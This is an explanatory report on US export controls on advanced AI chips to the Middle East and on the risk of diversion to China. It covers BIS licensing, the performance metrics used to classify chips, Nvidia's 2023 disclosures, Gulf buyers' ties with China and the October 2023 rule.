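# US export controls on AI chips to the Middle East and the diversion of chips to China

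## How US export controls on AI chips work

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export these chips to China or to a changing list of other countries. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It first imposed these controls on China in October 2022. In 2023 it began to require licenses for much of the Middle East, partly out of concern that China would get the chips, or access to their computing power, through a third country.

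The stated reasons for the controls are mainly military. In its October 2023 revision, BIS (2023) wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers help develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It added that China wants them to build AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The controls fail at their purpose if chips reach China through a permitted country, or if a Chinese firm remotely uses chips that stay there.

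### Why governments can control chips at all

Training a large AI system takes so much arithmetic that only specialized chips can do it fast enough. The most advanced projects each need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware. One of the best-known chips, Nvidia's H100, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022.

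Few firms can supply such chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Nvidia, a Californian company, accounted for about half of those and for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Like Google, Amazon and AMD, Nvidia designs its chips and has them made by TSMC, a manufacturer whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC buys its most complex machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the fast memory in each chip comes mostly from three other companies. Earlier US controls cut China's Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Its chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

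Export controls on AI chips are a form of what researchers call compute governance, which means using control over computing hardware ("compute"), and knowledge of where it is, to influence who can build and run powerful AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs, namely data, algorithms and skilled people. Large installations are hard to hide, partly because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, such as one that Amazon's cloud division announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can also keep other people from using it, which is not possible with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Inspectors can count chips, and engineers can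 measure their speed. Finally, the supply chain depends on a handful of companies, so a government with power over those companies can influence everyone who buys from them.

Export controls are one form of compute governance already in use. They affect allocation by changing which countries and companies get the hardware. They also give the government some visibility, because BIS learns from license applications who wants chips, how many, and where.

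The idea has weak points, some of which matter a great deal for diverted chips. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, but a copy of the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. A small diverted shipment is therefore more useful for running a leading model than for training one, although a service with many users still needs thousands of chips. Barnett also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. On those figures, a smuggled chip becomes more useful to its owner every year, at least until newer hardware overtakes it.

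Barnett thinks newly made chips are much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold and distributed. That is a reason to act before delivery, when an export license applies.

### Licenses, and how US law reaches a chip abroad

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A license under the EAR permits a particular transaction, specifying the goods, recipient, destination and purpose, often with conditions. Most goods don't need a license. BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for companies outside the United States, sets out the facts that determine whether one is required.

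An exporter first classifies the product using the Commerce Control List, a catalog of controlled products. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and servers containing them under 4A090. The entry gives the reasons for control, which the exporter checks against the destination country to see whether the sale needs a license. The exporter then checks who will use the product and for what, since a sale can need a license because of the buyer even when the destination doesn't require one. A license exception, which is a standing permission for transactions that meet set terms, may spare the exporter an application that the destination would otherwise require.

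These controls apply only to items "subject to the EAR", which BIS's *Part 734* defines to include US-origin goods wherever they are. A reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) can therefore need a US license, just as the original export did. The EAR still apply if a trader in Dubai sells an American-made server to a buyer in Shanghai, even if no American takes part in the sale.

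Foreign-made goods are also covered if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value, or more than 10% for the few destinations under the heaviest restrictions. Only parts that would themselves need a license for that destination count toward the threshold. For example, this provision would cover a $100,000 machine containing $20,000 of such parts if it were shipped to Iran, but not if it were shipped to most other countries.

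AI chips are harder to control, because an Nvidia chip can go from TSMC's plant in Taiwan to a server builder elsewhere in Asia and on to a data center in the Gulf without ever entering the United States. BIS controls such chips through the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made chip in the controlled category is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software. It is also subject to the EAR if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology. Leading chips are designed and manufactured using American technology, so in practice few fall outside the rule.

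In October 2023, BIS applied this rule to chips bound for certain groups of restricted countries. By August 2026, the text covered chips bound for "any location worldwide". The wider wording determines only whether a chip is subject to US export rules. Other parts of the regulations determine whether it needs a license.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces how chips change hands. Some customers buy from Nvidia and some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell. Others buy from small resellers around the world, who get their stock from a few large distributors. A foreign reseller who makes an illegal sale is liable under the EAR, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", but having jurisdiction over the sale does not give the US evidence of it. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless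 they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips.

Under that standard, suspicious signs in a transaction, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to inquire, and an exporter cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the answer. Enforcement is harder when the reseller is abroad. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an indictment and an extradition to put one on trial. American investigators may also need a foreign government's help to trace the chips through the reseller's records.

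### Country groups and presumptions

The EAR sort destination countries into lettered groups, and one country can be in several groups at once. In CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, a copy of the official table, columns A:1 to A:4 correspond to membership of international arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. Columns A:5 and A:6 are the US government's own lists of favored countries. Countries in A:5 get the most generous access to license exceptions under the EAR, according to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

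Group D lists countries that raise concerns about national security in general (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), or missile technology (D:4). Its D:5 subgroup covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

BIS updates these lists as US foreign policy changes. It removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, just over three months after the White House announced the end of the US arms embargo there. In July 2026, it moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 (Federal Register, 2026). But a country's group does not fully determine which exports need a license. After the move, BIS still required a license for advanced AI chips going to the UAE, except for government agencies and approved companies.

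When a sale needs a license, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of approval, meaning it expects to approve unless something about the case counts against it, or a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. In October 2023, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for advanced AI chips going to Macau or a D:5 country, and a presumption of approval for the other countries where it required a license. The presumption of approval did not cover buyers that were headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was.

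In practice, the license requirement came close to a ban for China, while for a country such as the UAE it let BIS find out about the buyer, attach conditions or hold an application before deciding. Because a presumption is only a policy for reviewing applications, BIS can change it without amending the country lists.

### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip counts as advanced depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. The regulations write it this way:

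TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third. The computation in AI systems consists largely of these steps. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula has a 2. A chipmaker's published speed therefore already includes the factor of 2, and multiplying that speed by the bit length gives the formula's result.

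The formula includes bit length because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the throughput, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying by the bit length cancels that gain, so a chip scores about the same whichever common AI format its maker advertises.

Nvidia's published specification for the H100, in the version for large servers, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The rules disregard the shortcut, which halves the speed to about 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. The same sum for other formats gives:

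| Number format | Published speed (trillions of operations per second) | Speed without sparsity | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the main control begins. The chip is much weaker at the 64-bit arithmetic used in traditional scientific computing, but this does not lower its TPP, which is based on its highest result across bit lengths.

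But TPP measures a single chip, and AI developers use thousands together. A buyer who links enough weaker chips can reach the same total performance, with some loss of efficiency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this among the things that export controls depend on someone being able to prevent, but provide no means of preventing.

### Three routes to computing power outside China

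A China-based firm can obtain restricted computing power from abroad by having chips re-shipped to it, buying them through a foreign subsidiary, or renting time on chips that someone else owns. A different legal test applies to each method.

The simplest case is re-shipment, in which someone buys chips in a third country and sends them on to China. The destination test covers this, because the shipment is a reexport to a D:5 country and the seller lacks the required license. Re-shipment is hard to detect, however, because the original sale may have been lawful, to a plausible buyer in a country that needed no license. The offense comes later, when the chips are held by people neither Nvidia nor BIS has ever dealt with. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. The estimate's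 range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, which suggests how little outsiders can see of the trade. Requiring a license for the intermediate country moves the check forward to the first sale, and this is much of the reason for extending the controls to the Middle East.

A Chinese company can also own chips abroad through a subsidiary that runs a data center in, say, Malaysia. The chips never enter China, so a test based on destination treats the sale as one to Malaysia. The headquarters rule, which BIS created in October 2023, covers such sales by requiring a license for advanced AI chips sold anywhere to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the buyer's own location makes no difference, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

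A headquarters test depends on the seller knowing who owns the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters search corporate filings for concealed links to restricted companies, and they rate the method as moderately effective. It can screen buyers before a sale but cannot show what happens to the chips afterward. It also misses buyers that have Chinese customers but no Chinese owner.

Chinese developers can rent AI chips through what the rules call remote access. A developer opens an account with a cloud provider, sends its work over the network to a data center in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, and gets the results back. The chips stay in the data center, and the provider still owns them. The provider may well be an Emirati or American company, so both the chips' destination and their owner's headquarters satisfy the rules.

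The last test is end use, meaning what someone intends to do with the item. According to BIS's guide, for example, a seller who knows, or has reason to know, that a customer is involved in weapons proliferation may need a license even if the destination alone would not require one. This test is poorly suited to rented computing, because a Chinese company training a commercial chatbot is not building weapons, and cloud providers do not ordinarily inspect what their customers compute.

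This gap was already known in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues noted that most AI development took place on rented chips and pointed to earlier proposals to close the gap by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a version of that requirement for large foreign users, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described cloud access as something BIS might regulate, and a remote-access rule followed in November. Ansari points out that identity checks are limited because a customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several others in different countries, none of which sees the whole.

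## The first license letters for the Middle East, 2022 to September 2023

Before publishing its October 2022 rule, BIS restricted AI chips through private letters to the companies that sold them. On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the A100, then its leading AI chip, or the H100, which was not yet on sale, to China or Russia. The requirement also covered later chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which chips exchange data, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. A few days later, AMD said officials had told it to stop shipping its top AI chip, the MI250, to China, but it believed it could still ship the older MI100, according to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022).

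Officials told Nvidia that they wanted to keep the chips from military users, including any who might get them through diversion. The Commerce Department published no explanation. The restrictions applied only to companies that had received a notice, as the law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (September 2022).

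BIS issued the public rule on October 7, 2022. It added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List and required licenses for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. BIS acknowledged in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that it had placed "company-specific restrictions" on AI chips in the preceding months. The new rule applied the same terms to every seller, but BIS had aimed it at China and put no general license requirement on chips for the Gulf states.

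### How a letter to one company works

BIS calls these notices "is informed" letters, because the company that receives one "is informed" that it needs a license for certain transactions. BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that each letter sets out which goods or activities need a license, how BIS will review applications, and how to submit one. The review policy can range from case-by-case evaluation to a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024). A company that ships without the license faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as one that breaks a published rule.

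A published rule can also take effect quickly, as the chip controls of October 2022 did within two weeks, with BIS collecting public comments afterward. The main differences are that a rule is public and applies to everyone, while a letter binds only its recipient. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer, said at a defense industry conference in the fall of 2023 that a company with a letter may have to stop selling a product while a competitor without one carries on. She said BIS was sending more of the letters to "get ahead of" new technologies before it had rules for them, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). A year earlier, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler had told clients in its *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) that BIS rarely used them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents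 American chip companies, had objected to the letters of 2022.

Lowenstein Sandler also identified the legal basis of Nvidia's first letter as Section 744.21 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will go to military users in listed countries. In 2022 the listed countries were Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, none of which is in the Middle East. But the provision covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales, so BIS could in principle have relied on it for a shipment to the Gulf if it feared that the chips would end up with the Chinese military.

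### What Nvidia disclosed in August 2023

The public learned of the Middle East requirement from an Nvidia regulatory filing dated August 28, 2023. Nvidia wrote that the government had told it of an additional license requirement for "a subset" of A100 and H100 products going to "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East". Nellis and Cherney (2023), in *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia, AMD to some Middle East*, reported the filing for Reuters two days later. They added, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that AMD had received a letter with similar restrictions. Both companies expected little immediate effect on revenue.

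Nvidia dated the notice to the second quarter of its fiscal year 2024, which ended on July 30, 2023, so at least four weeks passed before it became public.

Nvidia's wording was broader than most news reports, which described the requirement as a rule about the Middle East. "Other regions, including" implies that the Middle East was not the only region involved. "Certain customers" suggests that the requirement depended partly on who the buyers were, not only on where they were. Nvidia didn't name the customers or the countries, and it gave no reason. It also didn't publish separate sales figures for the Middle East, so outsiders couldn't work out how much business was affected.

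Commentators could only guess which countries the letters covered. In DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023), John Calabrese, who teaches US foreign policy at American University in Washington, suggested Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and thought Qatar and Israel were possible. Iran was an odd candidate because the United States already restricted exports there. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, doubted that the letters covered Israel because it was such a close ally. That left Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the region's most visible buyers, as the most likely targets.

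### "Has not blocked" sales

On August 31, a Commerce Department spokesperson replied that the Biden administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East", and the department declined to comment on letters to particular companies (Nellis, *U.S. says it has not blocked chip sales to Middle East*). A BIS spokesperson told The Verge that the law restricts what the bureau may publish about specific licenses (Lopatto, *Nvidia and AMD say they face new restrictions on AI chip sales*).

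The statement responded to some press reports of a ban. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *U.S. Bans Sales of Nvidia's H100, A100 GPUs to Middle East*, and Al-Monitor's *US denies it had 'blocked' AI chip sales* referred to a "no-export" list. Nvidia had disclosed only a license requirement, and it could still sell the chips with BIS approval, so its filing was compatible with the department's denial. Al-Monitor noted that the department had not directly addressed license restrictions.

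A license requirement can still work almost as a ban, as it had for China, and Dark Reading's *US Government Denies Blocking Sales of AI Chips to Middle East* (2023) raised that precedent. Outsiders could not tell whether the Middle East requirement worked the same way, because neither the review policy in the letters nor a record of BIS's decisions was public. Fox News reported that neither company had disclosed whether it had applied for a license. A licensing delay alone could also hurt a buyer, since new H100 orders already took about six months to arrive.

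That October, BIS adopted a presumption of approval, which is consistent with the department's denial but doesn't show that BIS had reviewed applications under the letters the same way.

### Gulf orders and ties with China

Washington gave no official reason, so most observers inferred that it feared the chips would reach China. Christopher Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told DW that the "primary concern" was that Chinese firms might use Middle Eastern countries to get chips they could not buy directly. The inference was natural, because officials had given diversion to military users as a reason for the 2022 letters. The circumstantial evidence for it varied considerably in quality.

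The orders were the best documented part. About two weeks before Nvidia's disclosure, *Saudi Arabia and UAE race to buy Nvidia chips to power AI* (Financial Times, 2023) reported that King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a Saudi research university, would receive 3,000 H100s, worth about $120 million, by the end of the year. The university already owned at least 200 A100s and was building a supercomputer, Shaheen III, with 700 units of another advanced Nvidia processor. The UAE had secured thousands of Nvidia chips, and a state-owned institute in Abu Dhabi had trained its language model, Falcon, on 384 A100s over two months. These figures came mostly from unnamed people close to the buyers.

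The same newspaper put Nvidia's worldwide shipments of H100s for 2023 at about 550,000, so KAUST's order was roughly 0.5 percent of that total. The order was still enough for a serious research machine. The newspaper cited estimates that OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on 1,024 of the older A100s.

In July 2023, the Emirati AI company G42 announced a deal worth about $900 million for supercomputers from Cerebras, an American chip designer, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Saudi Arabia acquires 3,000 Nvidia GPUs, UAE buys thousands*. A letter to Nvidia would not have restricted Cerebras unless BIS had also written to Cerebras.

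Observers worried about the buyers' ties to China rather than the size of their orders, which both governments' own ambitions could explain. KAUST was open about its ties. Saudi Gazette's *KAUST partnerships in China to accelerate knowledge, technology exchange* (2023) reports that the university signed agreements with institutions in Shenzhen in March 2023 and said that about 20% of its students and 34% of its postdoctoral researchers came from mainland China. Most of the staff at the KAUST laboratory building a Saudi language model were Chinese researchers. Two people at the university told the Financial Times that many Chinese AI specialists had come because they could not study or work in the United States, having graduated from universities on the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations that need special licenses to receive American technology.

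Saudi Arabia had also let Huawei's cloud business set up a data center in the country to support government services, according to the commentary site Informed Comment (2023). The site's contributor concluded that the Gulf states' relaxed approach to China "likely" explained the letters, but had no evidence of what officials had considered.

In the UAE, attention focused on G42, whose controlling owner, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, was also the country's national security adviser. Free Malaysia Today's *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023) reported in March, citing Bloomberg, that G42 had bought a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In June 2023, White House officials reportedly raised their concerns about G42 with the sheikh in person, according to the Washington Institute's later *G42 and the China-UAE-US Triangle*. The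 meeting took place in the same fiscal quarter as the notice to Nvidia. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has published proof of one, and observers in August 2023 did not know about the meeting.

Al-Sudairi, Hai and Alahmad (2023) argued in *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that Saudi Arabia was steering its relationship with China to suit its own priorities. They traced the kingdom's search for foreign technology back to the 1970s, long before China was a major partner. Between 2005 and 2015, 48% of the students on the main state scholarship program went to the United States. On this account, Saudi Arabia was using China for its own development and had reasons to protect its access to American suppliers. Soliman told DW that he did not think Washington expected either government to hand over chips deliberately. He guessed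 that officials worried more about espionage, reverse-engineering or accidental transfer. But a Saudi government acting in its own interest could still have allowed Chinese researchers to use its machines.

### Early reports of resale in China

By mid-2023 there was good evidence that restricted chips were on sale in China. For the Reuters article *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) spoke with ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China who could easily obtain small numbers of A100s. Two in Shenzhen's electronics market asked $20,000 for a chip, double the usual price. Only one of the ten said he could get H100s. The buyers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers, and the quantities were far too small to build a large language model from scratch. The reporters could not estimate the total trade.

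The vendors said some chips were surplus from large shipments to American companies, and others came through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. None of the vendors mentioned the Gulf. The Commerce Department told Reuters that reports of illicit purchases were "not a surprise" and that it investigated alleged violations.

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, examined how the Chinese military obtained AI chips. It found that most purchases went through intermediaries, including licensed distributors and shell companies, according to DW. It did not show that any of these intermediaries were in the Middle East.

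The closest thing to evidence of re-routing through the Gulf concerned Russia. In early September 2023, American, British and EU officials visited the UAE to discourage it from sending sanctioned goods to Russia, apparently including chips with AI uses. If such goods were reaching Russia through the UAE, they might well reach China the same way. But when the letters became known, there was no public record of A100s or H100s being shipped from the Gulf to China. BIS may have had such evidence and kept it private, or it may have acted on the risk alone, since Gulf orders were growing.

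### Other explanations

Washington may also have worried about what the Gulf governments would do with the chips. Iverna McGowan of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Financial Times that both governments frequently targeted journalists and human rights defenders, and that AI could strengthen unlawful surveillance. The concern had some basis in US policy, because BIS had cited human rights abuses in China as one reason for its October 2022 rule. It also overlapped with the concern about China. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had pledged to help build surveillance infrastructure for the planned Saudi city of NEOM, according to ChinaTalk's *China and the Middle East*.

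Dark Reading raised hacking as a possible motive, which made more sense for Iran than for the countries placing the large orders. Global Times (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, cited experts who said the American move would limit Saudi Arabia's development as well as China's. Owen Daniels, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought human rights might play a part and that the controls also signaled to Gulf partners how seriously Washington took its competition with China. Neither he nor the other experts DW consulted believed the United States was using the chips as leverage in talks on a Saudi defense pact or Saudi relations with Israel.

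Concern about China was the best supported of these interpretations, but the KAUST evidence pointed to a problem other than re-routing. Chinese researchers could use chips in Saudi Arabia without anyone shipping the chips to China, and BIS could prevent this through a license only by setting conditions on who may use the machine.

By October 2023, some KAUST staff were warning the university's leaders that it could lose its new supercomputer because of its Chinese relationships, according to *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues, 2023). AceGPT, an Arabic language model that a KAUST professor had built with two institutions in Shenzhen, had drawn particular attention. The university replied that this was one professor's research and had not run on its existing supercomputer, and that only its own system administrator and Hewlett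 Packard Enterprise, the American company building Shaheen III, would have physical and system-software access to the new machine. The chips had not yet arrived and no one had reported a refused license, but the possibility of a refusal was already giving people at the university a reason to limit their work with China.

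## The October 2023 rule and the countries it covered

On October 17, 2023, BIS released a rule that required licenses for advanced AI chips going to 43 more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Its earlier published controls on these chips had covered only China and Macau. Unlike the letters, the rule was public, so anyone could look up which countries it covered and how BIS would review applications. BIS also changed its test for an advanced chip and created the headquarters rule for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

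The rule took effect on November 17, but Nvidia did not get the full 30 days to prepare. On October 23, the government told the company that the controls already applied to its data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The government may have hurried because it feared stockpiling. In the rule's preamble, BIS argued that a six-month delay to its 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

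### Which chips needed a license

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. They were as fast as the originals at the arithmetic used in AI, so Chinese developers could still train large models on them with some loss of efficiency. BIS concluded that such chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped link speed from its criteria.

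*Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the emphasis on link speed as one of two oversights in the 2022 rule. The other was that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by using weaker chips in large numbers.

Removing link speed as a criterion was enough to bring Nvidia's China-only chips, the A800 and H800, under the rule. Nvidia lists the A100's speed on 16-bit numbers as 312 trillion operations per second without sparsity. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, just above the 4,800 limit. The A800 has the same TPP, and the H100 and H800 both have a TPP of about 15,800.

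To deal with weaker chips, BIS added a measure called performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters

Only silicon made with non-planar transistors counts toward the area, which generally means processes of 16 nanometers or below. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon made with older processes. According to an explainer by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Commerce official clarified in November 2023 that on-chip caches count toward the area but separate memory stacks do not. The A100 has about 826 square millimeters of logic, so its density is about 6.0. The H100 has more than three times the performance in 814 square millimeters, for a density of about 19.4.

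BIS could have simply lowered the TPP limit, but that would also have restricted gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips that it had no wish to control. Density helps to separate a small modern chip from a large old one with the same total performance. The limits work as follows:

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment in listed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 4,800 or more | Any | License |
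| Data center | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License |
| Data center | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | License exception available |
| Data center | 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | License exception available |
| Other, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | Any | License exception available |
| Other, such as gaming | Under 4,800 | Any | Not controlled under 3A090 |

A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400, half the main limit, needs a license if its logic covers 300 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 8. At 800 square millimeters the density falls to 3, and the seller can use the exception. At 1,600 square millimeters, which would take at least two large pieces of silicon, the density is 1.5 and entry 3A090 doesn't apply. A designer can still get below the limits by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this makes the chip more expensive.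 Mounting several small chips on one circuit board doesn't help, because BIS adds up the performance of the whole board.

The exception in the table is called Notified Advanced Computing. For China and other arms-embargoed destinations, the seller must notify BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the shipment may go ahead without a license. For Saudi Arabia or the UAE, the seller doesn't have to notify BIS and needs only a written purchase order and a buyer with no military connection. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, called these chips a "grey zone" because a company designing one for China had to consider that BIS might tighten the thresholds again.

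The line between data-center and other chips depends partly on marketing. CSET expected BIS to consider features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and how the maker advertises the chip. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800, so it qualified for the exception. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) submitted to BIS, warned that the problem of telling the two apart is "to some extent intractable".

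### The country list and the review policy

The rule requires a license for countries in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. *Bureau of Industry and Security Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing-integrated Circuits* (Aiello LeBeau, Seymour and colleagues, 2024) lists the 44 countries and Macau that this covered. In the Middle East, the list includes Bahrain, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, the UAE and Yemen. The other additions include eight African countries, the five Central Asian republics and Vietnam.

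Israel is in Country Group D:4 and Cyprus is in D:5, but both are exempt because they are also in A:6. Nvidia (2023) told investors the day the rule was released that the requirement covered Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam but not Israel. This settled what commentators had been guessing at since August, at least for the public rule.

BIS decided where AI chips needed a license largely by using these country groups, which it had drawn up earlier for other purposes. It acknowledged in the preamble that the added countries were in them because of national security concerns, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. The UAE was in D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs, but only D:4, the missile-technology group, triggered the license requirement.

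Twenty-two of the 44 countries, including China, were under a US arms embargo, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to them and to Macau. In the Middle East, this group included Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria. BIS applied a presumption of approval to the other 22, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to CSET, BIS would probably approve H100s for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, but would probably refuse them for the Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese one.

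A presumption of approval does not guarantee a quick answer. Nvidia warned investors that the government might not grant licenses or act on applications in time. BIS estimated that the changed license requirements would bring in only 200 applications a year.

Because chips pass through several countries during assembly and testing, BIS issued a temporary general license, valid until the end of 2025, that let foreign-owned companies in the listed countries continue assembling, testing and distributing chips for customers elsewhere. The license did not cover companies headquartered in a listed country or chips meant for Chinese-owned customers.

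### The reasons BIS gave

In the preamble, BIS said it wanted to obstruct diversion through third countries, particularly those with "AI commercial and research ties to the PRC" (China). Saudi Arabia fits that description, since CSET found that, among the 43 added countries, Chinese researchers most often wrote AI papers with colleagues in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Joint papers are evidence of contact, but they don't show that chips changed hands. BIS cited open-source reporting, public comments and intelligence for the changes as a whole, but it named no company, shipment or route when explaining the longer country list.

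BIS also said Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China, which was legal at the time and therefore not diversion. Before November 2023, a Chinese cloud company could buy H100s for a site in Singapore without a license. Nvidia could also legally sell the A800 in China. BIS was changing the law to cover these cases, whereas it lengthened the country list partly to help enforce existing law.

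The license requirement's second purpose was monitoring, which explains why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would require a license it expected to grant. The BIS press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) says the requirement for the added countries would provide "greater visibility for compliance monitoring and enforcement".

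BIS justified the controls on military grounds, citing the possible use of advanced AI models in unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic missiles, among other things. The press release also listed facial-recognition surveillance and human rights abuses as dangers of advanced AI in general. However, BIS based the new license requirement for the Gulf states on the risk of diversion, not on what their own governments might do with the chips.

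### How the headquarters rule works

The headquarters rule applies outside the listed countries, including in close US allies such as Germany and Japan. It requires a license only when the seller has "knowledge" that the chips are for a company whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider running servers abroad, where it could continue training AI models because the earlier controls did not apply.

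According to CSET, BIS had never before tried to prevent circumvention by testing where a buyer was headquartered. The change was significant because it restricted Chinese companies even in countries where their competitors could buy the same chips freely. But the exception for weaker chips still applied, so by CSET's reading, a British subsidiary of ByteDance could buy RTX 4090 cards without a license.

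CSET expected the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to review H100 exports to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case. But BIS's published text of the regulation, as amended in April 2024, sets a presumption of denial for any company whose headquarters or parent is in a D:5 country. It allows case-by-case review for some weaker chips, but not for top data-center chips such as the H100.

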